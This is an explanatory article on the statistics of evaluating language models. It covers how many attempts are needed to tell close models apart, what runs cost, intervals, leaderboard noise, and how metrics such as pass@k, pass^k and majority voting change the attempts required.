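# How many runs a language model evaluation needs, what they cost, and when a cheaper measure will do

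## What an evaluation score estimates and what it is paid for in

To evaluate a language model, an evaluator gives it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, then grades the answers and reports the share that were right. A question may be a competition maths problem with one numerical answer, or a task for an agent, which is a model that works in steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. For an agent task, a program usually checks the end result and marks it as a pass or a fail.

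A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer, so the score varies too. An evaluator would therefore like to know the model's success probability on each question, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if the model tried the question endlessly. An attempt is one generated answer or one complete agent run. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) treat each attempt as the toss of a weighted coin, with a different weight for every question.

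Nobody can observe the weight directly. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) points out that computing it exactly would require grading every answer the model could generate. Evaluators therefore estimate it from the share of several attempts that succeed. With five attempts, that share can only be a multiple of 20%, so a question with a success probability of exactly 50% will never score 50%. About one time in sixteen, all five attempts at it will succeed or all five will fail.

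Evaluation scores can vary between runs even with the randomness switched off. Most software allows this through a temperature setting, which at 0 makes the model always take the most probable token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem in real software. Over ten identical runs at temperature 0, one agent solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of the tasks. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. The setting also changed what was being measured, since the same agent averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

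How much repeated runs matter depends on the questions. For *AgentLens* (2026), evaluators ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The evaluators had chosen a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so half is probably higher than usual. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. Results were more consistent in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer. An agent running the Astra model at low effort got full credit on 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and on six tasks in none, so the four extra runs added very little information about its score. The variance of a single attempt is p(1 − p), where p is the success probability, so it is 0.25 when p is 50% and only about 0.01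 when p is 99%.

### The results table

The raw product of an evaluation is a table with a row for each of M questions and a column for each of N attempts. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, build their whole method on it. Every further attempt by the same model on the same question is a repeat, and each column is one pass over the benchmark, that is, one attempt at every question. Here is an invented example with four questions and five attempts, where 1 marks a success:

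| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Score of the pass | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 25% | **45%** |

The average accuracy is the share of all attempts that succeed, which here is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Averaging the four row shares or the five column scores gives the same number. Papers also call it avg@N or pass@1, but pass@1 doesn't always mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, defines it in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* as the pooled result of all repeats, which would be all five columns of the table. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents compute it from a single run per task, which would be one column.

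An evaluator who had stopped after the first column would have reported 75%. Scores on real benchmarks vary less than this, because averaging over more rows removes more of the luck, but they still vary. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each, and the gap between a set-up's best and worst passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make software run faster, the leading agent scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds and came first each time. Three agents further down, with averages between 17.8% and 20.7%, changed order from round to round.

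### Standard errors and intervals

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates. For a single pass over n questions with right-or-wrong grading, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score. A score of 50% has a standard error of 5 points on 100 questions and 2.5 points on 400.

An evaluator who repeats runs first has to decide which value the score should estimate. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of uncertainty: prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently, and data noise, which comes from the particular questions chosen from all those of the same kind. In Wang's example, each of two models always gives the same answer to a given question, and one is right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions while the other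 is right on 52. Neither has any prediction noise, but a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either count by about five, so the lead of two is weak evidence of which model is better at questions of that kind.

The small table shows how far apart the two readings can be:

- Suppose the evaluator cares only about questions A to D. Each row then contributes q(1 − q)/(N − 1), where q is its share correct, which gives 0, 0.06, 0.04 and 0. Add these up, divide by M² = 16, take the square root, and the standard error is 7.9 points.
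- Suppose the four questions stand for a whole family of similar ones. Miller then works from the spread of the row shares (100%, 60%, 20%, 0%), and the standard error is 22 points.

Treating all twenty attempts as separate questions in the one-pass formula gives 11 points, which is wrong on either reading. Miller warns against this because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the family of questions. Endless repeats would reduce the 7.9 points to zero, but the 22 only to about 21. A later section covers how to split a budget given this limit.

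A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. On the first reading, the example gives 45% ± 15.5 points, or 29.5% to 60.5%. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains. People commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the true value lies in the one range they calculated.

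A credible interval does have the everyday meaning, but the evaluator has to supply a prior, an assumption about which values were plausible before seeing any data. Hariri and colleagues mostly use the uniform prior, which treats every success probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible at the start. In practice, this means adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each row. The example then has 13 successes in 28 attempts, which gives an estimate of 46.4% and a 95% credible interval of roughly 32% to 61%. Hariri and colleagues also prove that this prior ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so using it gives the evaluator an interval but doesn't improve the ranking.

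The two kinds of interval diverge when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The model succeeded on Question A in all five attempts, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for that question runs from 54% to 99.6%, which seems a much fairer estimate from five attempts. The usual formula also understates uncertainty on small benchmarks. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. For benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, they recommend either a credible interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected formula for proportions that standard statistical software includes.

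A score or ranking has converged when further attempts no longer change it by an amount that matters. For rankings, Hariri and colleagues measure convergence as the smallest number of attempts per question after which the order of the models matches the order from all 80 attempts and stays that way. The order from 80 attempts is itself an estimate, since 80 is just a large number that was feasible to run. On AIME'25, one of their four maths benchmarks, the order of eleven models did not reliably settle within 80 attempts.

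### The bill

Evaluators pay by the attempt. For one model on one benchmark,

cost = questions × attempts per question × price of one attempt.

Evaluators usually call the middle factor "repeats" and count the first attempt among them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper about ending evaluations early, illustrates how fast the product grows. A suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and 5 repeats needs one million calls for a single model. Comparing it with a second model doubles that number, as does running the old and new versions of a model under the same conditions.

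Few evaluators run anything so large. Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into its main index. One of them, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks about long documents, and the firm runs each task five times, for 500 attempts per model. All nine benchmarks together take 6,252 attempts. The number of attempts is a poor guide to cost because some attempts are much longer than others. Nearly half are answers to 3,000 factual questions, while 91 are office projects in which the agent may take up to 500 turns. The firm runs every benchmark in the index with fewer than 150 questions three or five times, except the office projects, which it runs once, presumably because each attempt is so long.

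Research on evaluation itself needs far more attempts. For *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues ran each of 20 models 80 times on every question in four benchmarks. Each benchmark has only 30 questions, so this took 48,000 attempts per benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 agent runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. The number of tokens each run uses explains why so many agent papers stop at one run per task.

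Halving the standard error of an evaluation score takes four times as many attempts, so it costs four times as much. For a question with a 50% success probability, 100 attempts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, 400 give 2.5, and 10,000 give 0.5. The same rule applies to comparisons between models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis on SWE-bench Verified in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

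### Who needs fine distinctions

Large differences between models take little testing to detect, and many evaluators don't need to detect smaller ones. Those who do are often choosing between two good models. Miller gives the example of a company that wants help with coding and maths and is comparing two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on two benchmarks and Galleon leads by 2.5 on the third, so Dreadnought looks like the better choice. With standard errors included, only Galleon's lead holds up, because it comes from a benchmark of 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's leads comes from a benchmark of only 164. Bjarnason and colleagues note that a reported gain of 3 points can be enough for a company to adopt a new model, and that a gain of this size on a single run may be due to luck alone.

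Developers often have to judge even smaller differences in score. Training a large model twice to find out which of two datasets is better is too expensive, so they train a small model on each and choose the dataset whose model scores higher. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such choices hold for larger models, and finds that benchmarks are more reliable guides when the differences between models' scores are large relative to the noise. Scores also vary with when the developer saves the model. Across the last 30 saved copies of a small model from one training run, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. An apparent one-point gain from a change to the training data may therefore be due to when the model was saved. Repeated runs of the same saved copy would not reveal this, so Heineman and colleagues average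 over several copies instead.

Safety tests also compare scores with fixed thresholds. Anthropic has committed to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. A variant without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Further attempts would have narrowed the interval around the score but would not have fixed either problem.

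## How many attempts it takes to tell two close models apart

Suppose one model succeeds on 51% of attempts and another on 50%, and an evaluator wants to test which is better. The test could find a difference between models that are equally good, or miss a difference that exists. The number of attempts needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often the evaluator is willing to tolerate each error.

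### The formula

In the simplest case, each attempt by a model succeeds independently with the same probability p. The model's score over n attempts then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two models are close, so one value of p will do for both. If their scores are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, 2p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root of that.

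In the usual test, two models count as different when their scores are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. If the models are equally good, this gives a false alarm 5% of the time. In the formula below, α is this 5% and z_α/2 is the 1.96. The α is divided by 2 because the test is two-sided, with half of the false alarms favouring each model.

If there is a real gap, the observed difference will scatter around it from one evaluation to the next. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For 80% of evaluations to pass the test, the gap therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than the threshold of 1.96, which makes 2.80 in total. The 0.84 is z_β, where β is the chance of missing the gap, here 20%. The other 80% is the power of the test. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

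n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / gap²

attempts per model. The table shows the results for a two-sided 5% test.

| Gap | p near 50%, 80% power | p near 50%, 90% power | p near 90%, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 530 | 140 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,100 | 570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 13,100 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 52,500 | 14,100 |

The table gives attempts per model, so comparing two models takes twice as many in total. Comparing one model with a fixed threshold takes half the number in the table, because only one score is uncertain.

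Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many attempts, because the standard error must also be halved. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how a language model's stored memories drift between models, had 172 test cases, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.033 on its scale, but the effect it observed was 0.009. Detecting an effect that small would take 10 to 15 times as many cases, so the pilot could not distinguish a small effect from none. The same relationship applies when people grade the answers. *How Many Raters Do You Need?* compared two hypothetical models at various degrees of similarity and found that telling close ones apart took more human raters than evaluators typically recruit.

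An evaluator with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the smallest gap that n attempts per model will detect with the chosen power. This gap, called the minimum detectable effect, is 2.80 × √(2p(1 − p)/n), or 6.3 points with 1,000 attempts per model and p near 50%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that it differs from the threshold for significance. With 9,800 attempts per model, the test detects a true gap of 2 points 80% of the time, but any observed difference above 1.4 points is significant. A true gap of 1.4 points would produce a significant result about half the time.

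It is also easy to lose track of what n counts. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional narratives sway a model's decisions, gives the smallest detectable effect for its full sample of 14,618 as 2.2 points in one place and 1.6 in another. The formula gives 1.6 if 14,618 is the number per condition, and 2.2 if it is the total for two conditions. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, lists 2 points as the smallest detectable gap for 1,500 questions, but the formula gives about 5. Each entry in its table uses ten random subsets of the stated size, so the 2-point figure is based on 15,000 attempts per model, for which the formula gives 1.6.

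### When questions differ in difficulty

The coin-toss formula assumes that a model's attempts are independent and have the same success probability, but on a real benchmark some questions are easy and others nearly impossible. Whether this variation lowers or raises the number of attempts needed depends on what the evaluator wants the score to estimate.

It helps if only these particular questions matter and each one gets the same number of attempts. Imagine a benchmark of two questions, one that the model always solves and one that it never solves. Its score is 50%, so the formula assumes the maximum amount of noise, but the score never changes. In general, the right quantity to put in the formula is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, and this equals

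p̄(1 − p̄) − (variance of the success probabilities across questions),

where p̄ is the average success probability. Miller works through a case in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The average of p(1 − p) is then 1/6 instead of 1/4, so a 1-point gap takes about 26,200 attempts per model instead of 39,200. For a fixed set of questions, the table above therefore gives upper limits. The power analysis on SWE-bench Verified mentioned in the previous section fits this pattern: its 36 runs for a 1-point gain come to 18,000 attempts, less than half the number in the table.

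Differences in difficulty between questions make two models harder to tell apart if the questions stand for a larger family, because repeating questions does not reduce data noise. Asking 30 questions about 1,300 times each would reach 39,200 attempts, but a different 30 might well favour the other model. Miller's version of the formula gives the number of questions instead of attempts, and includes a term for how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions even though the models have no prediction noise. A later section covers how much an evaluator gains by comparing the models question by question.

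The factor of 2 in the formula also assumes that the two models' random draws are independent. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) instead used the same random numbers to draw both models' tokens, so that two models with the same probabilities for the next token would choose the same one. This leaves the expected difference in scores unchanged, but much of the shared randomness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For several Llama models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, the method gave the same conclusions with up to 40% fewer samples. It requires control over the random draws and assumes that the models share a vocabulary of tokens, so it suits variants of one model better than rival companies' products. The savings are probably smaller for long answers, since the two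 models' texts soon diverge.

### Two models 1.3 points apart

Hariri and colleagues simulated eleven models by giving each one a fixed success probability on each of 30 questions and tossing weighted coins in place of generating answers. They therefore knew the true ranking, which nobody knows for real models. Two of the models had average success probabilities of 60.8% and 62.13%, a gap of 1.33 points. In one simulated evaluation with 80 attempts per question, far more than most real evaluations use, the weaker model scored higher.

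Over many simulations, the better model ranked first 83.7% of the time with 80 attempts per question, 94.7% with 199, and 96.9% with 285. Running 199 attempts per question takes 5,970 attempts per model, or nearly 12,000 for the pair.

The z-score is the difference between the two estimated scores divided by the standard error of that difference. It reached 1.645 at about 199 attempts and 1.96 at about 285, which is why those two counts were chosen. If the estimates follow a bell curve, those values correspond to 95% and 97.5% confidence that the models are in the right order, close to what the simulation found.

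With 285 attempts per question, an evaluation passes the usual significance test only about half the time. The typical z-score at that number of attempts is 1.96, which is also the test's threshold, and individual evaluations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1, so about half of them fall short. Likewise, an evaluator who requires a z-score of 1.645 and runs 199 attempts per question will miss the target about half the time.

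| Attempts per question | Attempts per model | Better model ranks first | Difference passes a two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2,400 | 83.7% | about 20% |
| 199 | 5,970 | 94.7% | 38% |
| 285 | 8,550 | 96.9% | 50% |
| 580 | 17,400 | 99.7% | 80% |

The first three ranking percentages come from the simulation, and the last row and last column are calculations from Hariri and colleagues' figures. The typical z-score grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so raising it from 1.645 to the 2.80 needed for 80% power takes 199 × (2.80/1.645)², or about 580 attempts per question. For this gap, the coin-toss formula would give about 21,000 attempts per model instead of 17,400. The number is lower here because the simulated questions differ in difficulty.

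By the same calculation, about 52 attempts per question give an 80% chance of putting the two models in the right order, and an 80% chance of a significant difference takes eleven times as many. The right order is enough for someone choosing between two equally priced models, who would lose just 1.33 points by choosing wrong, but a developer who wants to publish the claim that a new model beats an old one needs a significant difference.

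Hariri and colleagues also recommend not declaring a winner while the two models' intervals overlap. If these are two separate 95% intervals of similar width, this rule is stricter than the usual test. The scores must differ by about 2.77 standard errors of the difference instead of 1.96, and 80% power then takes about 960 attempts per question. An evaluator who can run only 580 should calculate an interval for the difference itself and check whether it includes zero.

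### Why a leaderboard is harder than a pair

To rank a whole leaderboard correctly, an evaluator has to separate every pair of neighbours, so the closest pair sets the requirement. Of Hariri and colleagues' eleven invented models, one averages 36.04% and two others average 36.42%. The two at 36.42% are exactly tied, so no number of attempts will separate them. The 0.38-point gap between them and the 36.04% model is 3.5 times smaller than the gap between the 60.8% and 62.13% models, so it takes about 12 times as many attempts to detect, or more than 200,000 per model for 80% power. If the eleven averages were evenly spaced across their range of about 23% to 73%, neighbours would be 5 points apart, and by the same formula each model would need at most 1,570 attempts.

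The same thing happens with real models. Hariri and colleagues formed 50 different groups of five from a pool of 20 models and measured how many attempts per question each group needed before its order settled. On AIME'25, some groups needed fewer than ten on average and others more than 70. All the groups were the same size, so the difference came from which models were in them. Adding models makes it more likely that some will have close scores. With all 20 models, the order did not settle within 80 attempts in some resampled runs on each of the four benchmarks.

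A leaderboard also compares many pairs of models at once, and each comparison has its own chance of a false alarm. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate among all the ordered pairs of models. With ten models there are 90 ordered pairs, so the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 3.26 standard errors, and 80% power for any one pair takes 2.1 times as many attempts as it would without the correction. With twenty models it takes about 2.6 times as many. Crowding matters more than the correction, because doubling the number of models in the same range of scores roughly halves the gap between neighbours, which alone quadruples the number of attempts needed.

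Many published leaderboards use far too few questions to tell close models apart. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks with a total of 28,659 questions. Only three of the differences were significant, and the median z-score was 0.17. If a gap with that z-score were real, detecting it with 80% power would take about 270 times as many questions.

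More expensive benchmarks have far fewer questions. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran thirteen models once each on 413 legal research questions and reported standard errors of about 2 points. The scores range from 12.6% to 42.9%, so the benchmark easily separates the best models from the worst. But by the published standard errors, only two of the twelve pairs of models next to each other in the ranking differ significantly. The gap between the top two models, at 42.9% and 40.0%, is smaller than one standard error of the difference.

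*APEX-Accounting* (2026) was much better at telling models apart, using about 160 tasks. Of its 36 pairs of models, 34 differed significantly even after a correction for multiple comparisons. The two exceptions were pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 1.2 and 1.9 points apart, while neighbours 3.7 and 3.8 points apart narrowly reached significance. The benchmark gives partial credit and compares models task by task, both of which usually reduce noise, and it has only nine models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) cautions that the share of neighbours that can't be told apart depends on how close the chosen models' scores are, as well as on the benchmark.

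Scores are often closest together at the top of a leaderboard, where people look first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to see how stable the ranking of its 173 entries was. Two entries tied for first with 79.2%. Each came first in about 30% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. The benchmark could not determine the order within a leading group of 13 entries.

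The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it inflated the leaders' scores by 0.9 points. During 2025 the top score on the benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks.

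### The smallest gap that matters

Because the cost depends so heavily on the gap, an evaluator should choose the smallest gap that would change the decision before running any attempts. Medical researchers routinely do something similar. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating in advance how many cases a study needs to detect a meaningful or clinically important difference. It also warns that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. With 39,200 attempts per model, a 1-point gap will usually be statistically significant, whether or not it is large enough to change the decision.

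Suppose a company sends 10,000 requests a month to a model, and each failure costs $2 in staff time to fix. A better model would cost $400 more a month. Each point of improvement prevents 100 failures and saves $200, so the company should switch only if the gap is at least 2 points. If both models succeed about half the time, a test that can detect a 2-point gap takes 9,800 attempts per model. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 39,200, and the extra attempts would mostly help detect improvements too small to pay for the switch.

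*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an underpowered experiment is likely to miss a real difference and to exaggerate any difference it does find. Suppose the company saves money by buying only 390 attempts per model, enough to detect a 10-point gap, when the true gap is 2 points. It will find a significant difference only about 9% of the time. When it does, the observed difference will be at least 7 points, more than three times the true gap, and about one in fifteen of these significant results will favour the worse model.

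The formula also needs a value for p. An evaluator without an estimate can use 50%, which gives the highest number of attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends estimating p with a small pilot and adding a margin because the estimate is uncertain. A pilot that repeats each question a few times also shows how much the questions differ in difficulty, and accounting for those differences can considerably reduce the number of attempts needed.

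If the evaluator can't afford the required number of attempts, Miller suggests calculating the minimum detectable effect and deciding whether the evaluation is worth running. A company that cares about a 2-point difference but can pay for only 1,000 attempts per model would have less than a 15% chance of detecting it. It would do better to find a less noisy measure or choose the cheaper model.

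## How the choice of metric changes the number of attempts

The calculations so far used average accuracy, but an evaluator can score the same results in other ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In majority voting, the model answers many times and only its most frequent answer counts. Telling the same two models apart can take far more attempts with one of these metrics than with another.

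If a question has success probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the success probability p when k is 1, and the gap between them widens quickly as k grows. A question with a 50% success probability has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%.

The score for a whole benchmark is the average of these values over its questions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that putting the benchmark's average accuracy into the formula generally gives a different number. Pass^k comes from τ-bench (2024), which tests how well agents handle customers' requests. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite its results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts.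 Putting the 61% average into the formula would give only 2% for eight attempts. The actual figure is much higher because the agent could do some tasks almost every time.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts at a question succeeded. Putting c/n into the formulas above seems natural, but it gives biased results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed the estimator that most evaluators now use:

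pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those groups of k that contain only failures. The τ-bench estimator for pass^k works the same way, and counts the groups that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Question B in the first section's results table had three successes in five attempts. Five attempts form ten pairs, of which one contains two failures and three contain two successes, so the estimates are 90% for pass@2 and 30% for pass^2. Putting the observed success rate of 60% into the formulas gives 84% and 36%. This shortcut is wrong because it lets the same attempt count twice within a pair, as if it were two independent attempts.

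Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear better just because it was run more often. The shortcut overestimates pass^k. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and raises the observed success rate to the power k. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 59%, but this method would give 70% on average.

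The unbiased estimators need at least k attempts per question, because otherwise there are no groups of k to count. A benchmark of 500 questions therefore needs at least 4,000 attempts for pass@8, whereas 500 attempts, one per question, are enough to estimate average accuracy. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that evaluators who can't run k attempts per question must extrapolate from fewer.

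### How each metric magnifies error

The slope of a metric is the amount it changes when p changes slightly:

- for pass@k, the slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1);
- for pass^k, the slope is k·p^(k−1).

When p is 90%, the slope of pass^8 with respect to p is 8 × 0.9⁷, or about 3.8. An error of 1 point in p therefore becomes an error of about 3.8 points in pass^8, and the standard error grows by the same factor.

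This holds when n is much larger than k. For smaller n, Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimator on one question:

Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k.

The part in square brackets is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. The more the groups overlap, the less independent evidence they provide. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. This answers one objection Hariri and colleagues raise, that pass@k has no exact variance formula.

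The formula gives these standard errors for p = 90% and k = 8:

| Attempts at the question | Standard error of p | Standard error of pass^8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.6 points | 49.5 points | 4.7 |
| 16 | 7.5 points | 31.4 points | 4.2 |
| 32 | 5.3 points | 21.2 points | 4.0 |
| Very many | close to 0 | close to 0 | 3.8 |

With eight attempts there is only one group of eight, so the estimate for each question is either 0% or 100%, and its variance is about 50% higher than the slope predicts. The excess falls to 20% with 16 attempts and 9% with 32, so it makes sense to set n at two to four times k, as *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends. *QuestA* (2025) used at least twice k, and *CodeGen* (2022) ran 200 attempts for values of k up to 100.

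The standard error is 3.8 times as large with pass^8 as with average accuracy, but the gap between two models also grows. If one model succeeds on a question 90% of the time and another 91%, their pass^8 values are 43.0% and 47.0%. The gap grows from 1 point to 4, nearly the same factor as the standard error. With n well above k, telling the two models apart on this question therefore takes about as many attempts with pass^8 as with average accuracy.

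### Where a metric stops responding

The real loss comes from questions where the slope is close to zero. The metric has saturated there: the models' success probabilities may differ, but their scores hardly do. Here is the effect of a 1-point improvement on an easy question and on a hard one:

| Question | Success probability | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% → 91% | 100.0% → 100.0% | 43.0% → 47.0% |
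| Hard | 10% → 11% | 57.0% → 60.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Pass@8 registers only the improvement on the hard question, and pass^8 only the improvement on the easy one. Suppose these two questions make up the whole benchmark, and the evaluator wants 80% power in a two-sided 5% test. The slopes then give the number of attempts per model, divided equally between the questions:

| Where the better model leads by 1 point | Average accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 |
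|---|---|---|---|
| On both questions | 14,100 | 28,300 | 28,300 |
| Only on the easy question | 56,500 | out of reach | 28,300 |
| Only on the hard question | 56,500 | 28,300 | out of reach |

If the better model leads on both questions, pass@8 and pass^8 each need twice as many attempts as average accuracy, because half of the attempts go to a question on which the metric can't distinguish the models. If it leads on only one, the metric that is sensitive to that question needs half as many attempts as average accuracy, because the other question adds no noise to it. The other metric won't reveal the difference with any realistic number of attempts. An evaluator rarely knows in advance where two models will differ, so average accuracy is the safer choice for telling them apart.

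On questions of medium difficulty, a small difference between models barely changes pass^8 or pass@8. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the slope of pass^8 with respect to p is above 1 only when p is above 74%, and the slope of pass@8 is above 1 only when p is below 26%. When p is 50%, both slopes are 1/16, so a 1-point difference in p changes either metric by about 0.06 points. Average accuracy weights all questions equally.

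Milletarì and Kundu found the same effect in real agents. They compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on about 500 business tasks in five areas, such as retail and banking support. The trained version had higher average accuracy in every area, by 3.9 to 14.5 points, with standard errors of about 1 point. The overall difference was no longer significant at pass@5, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable at pass@20. The training seems mostly to have raised the success rate on tasks that the original model could already do sometimes, most of which it could also complete if given 20 attempts.

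*MaP* (2025), a framework for evaluating models during training, appears to argue the opposite. It recommends pass@k partly because its variance is much lower than that of a single attempt. But the pass@k estimate in that comparison uses many attempts, and averaging the same attempts would also reduce the variance. Variance also falls when scores saturate. If one model has a 90% chance of success on every question and another has a 95% chance, both will have a pass@8 of almost exactly 100% in every evaluation, and the low variance won't help to distinguish them.

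The estimates can also reach 0% or 100% when the true values don't. With 16 attempts at a question, the pass^8 estimate is 0% if the model succeeded seven times or fewer, and the pass@8 estimate is 100% if it succeeded nine times or more. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two tests to deal with this. One compares which tasks the agent completed on every run, and the other compares the number of successful runs per task. The second can detect an improvement from one success to two, which the first would miss.

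### Majority voting

Majority voting suits questions with short answers that are easy to compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. It scores only the most frequent answer, so the number of attempts it needs depends on the margin γ, the difference in probability between the model's most probable answer and its second most probable. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how often a vote of K attempts will return an answer other than the most probable one.

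Start with one rival answer. Give each attempt +1 if it produces the most frequent answer, −1 if it produces the rival, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is expected to be at least γ, and the rival can tie or win only if the average comes out at zero or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray, limits the probability of this to exp(−Kγ²/2). With A possible answers there are A − 1 rivals, so the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most

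(A − 1) × exp(−Kγ²/2).

To keep this below a chosen error rate ε, it is enough to have

K ≥ 2 × ln((A − 1)/ε) / γ².

With two possible answers and 95% certainty, ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so K must be at least 6.0/γ²:

| Margin | Example with two answers | Votes that are always enough | Votes needed in practice, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 75% against 25% | 24 | 9 |
| 10 points | 55% against 45% | 600 | 270 |
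| 2 points | 51% against 49% | 15,000 | 6,800 |

The last column uses the bell-curve approximation. The bound is more than twice as high as the approximation because it has to hold for any distribution of answers with that margin. Both vote counts grow with 1/γ², as with the gap between two models, so a margin one fifth as large takes 25 times as many votes. The number of possible answers has a smaller effect than the margin. With ten answers and a 10-point margin, the bound rises from 600 votes to about 1,040.

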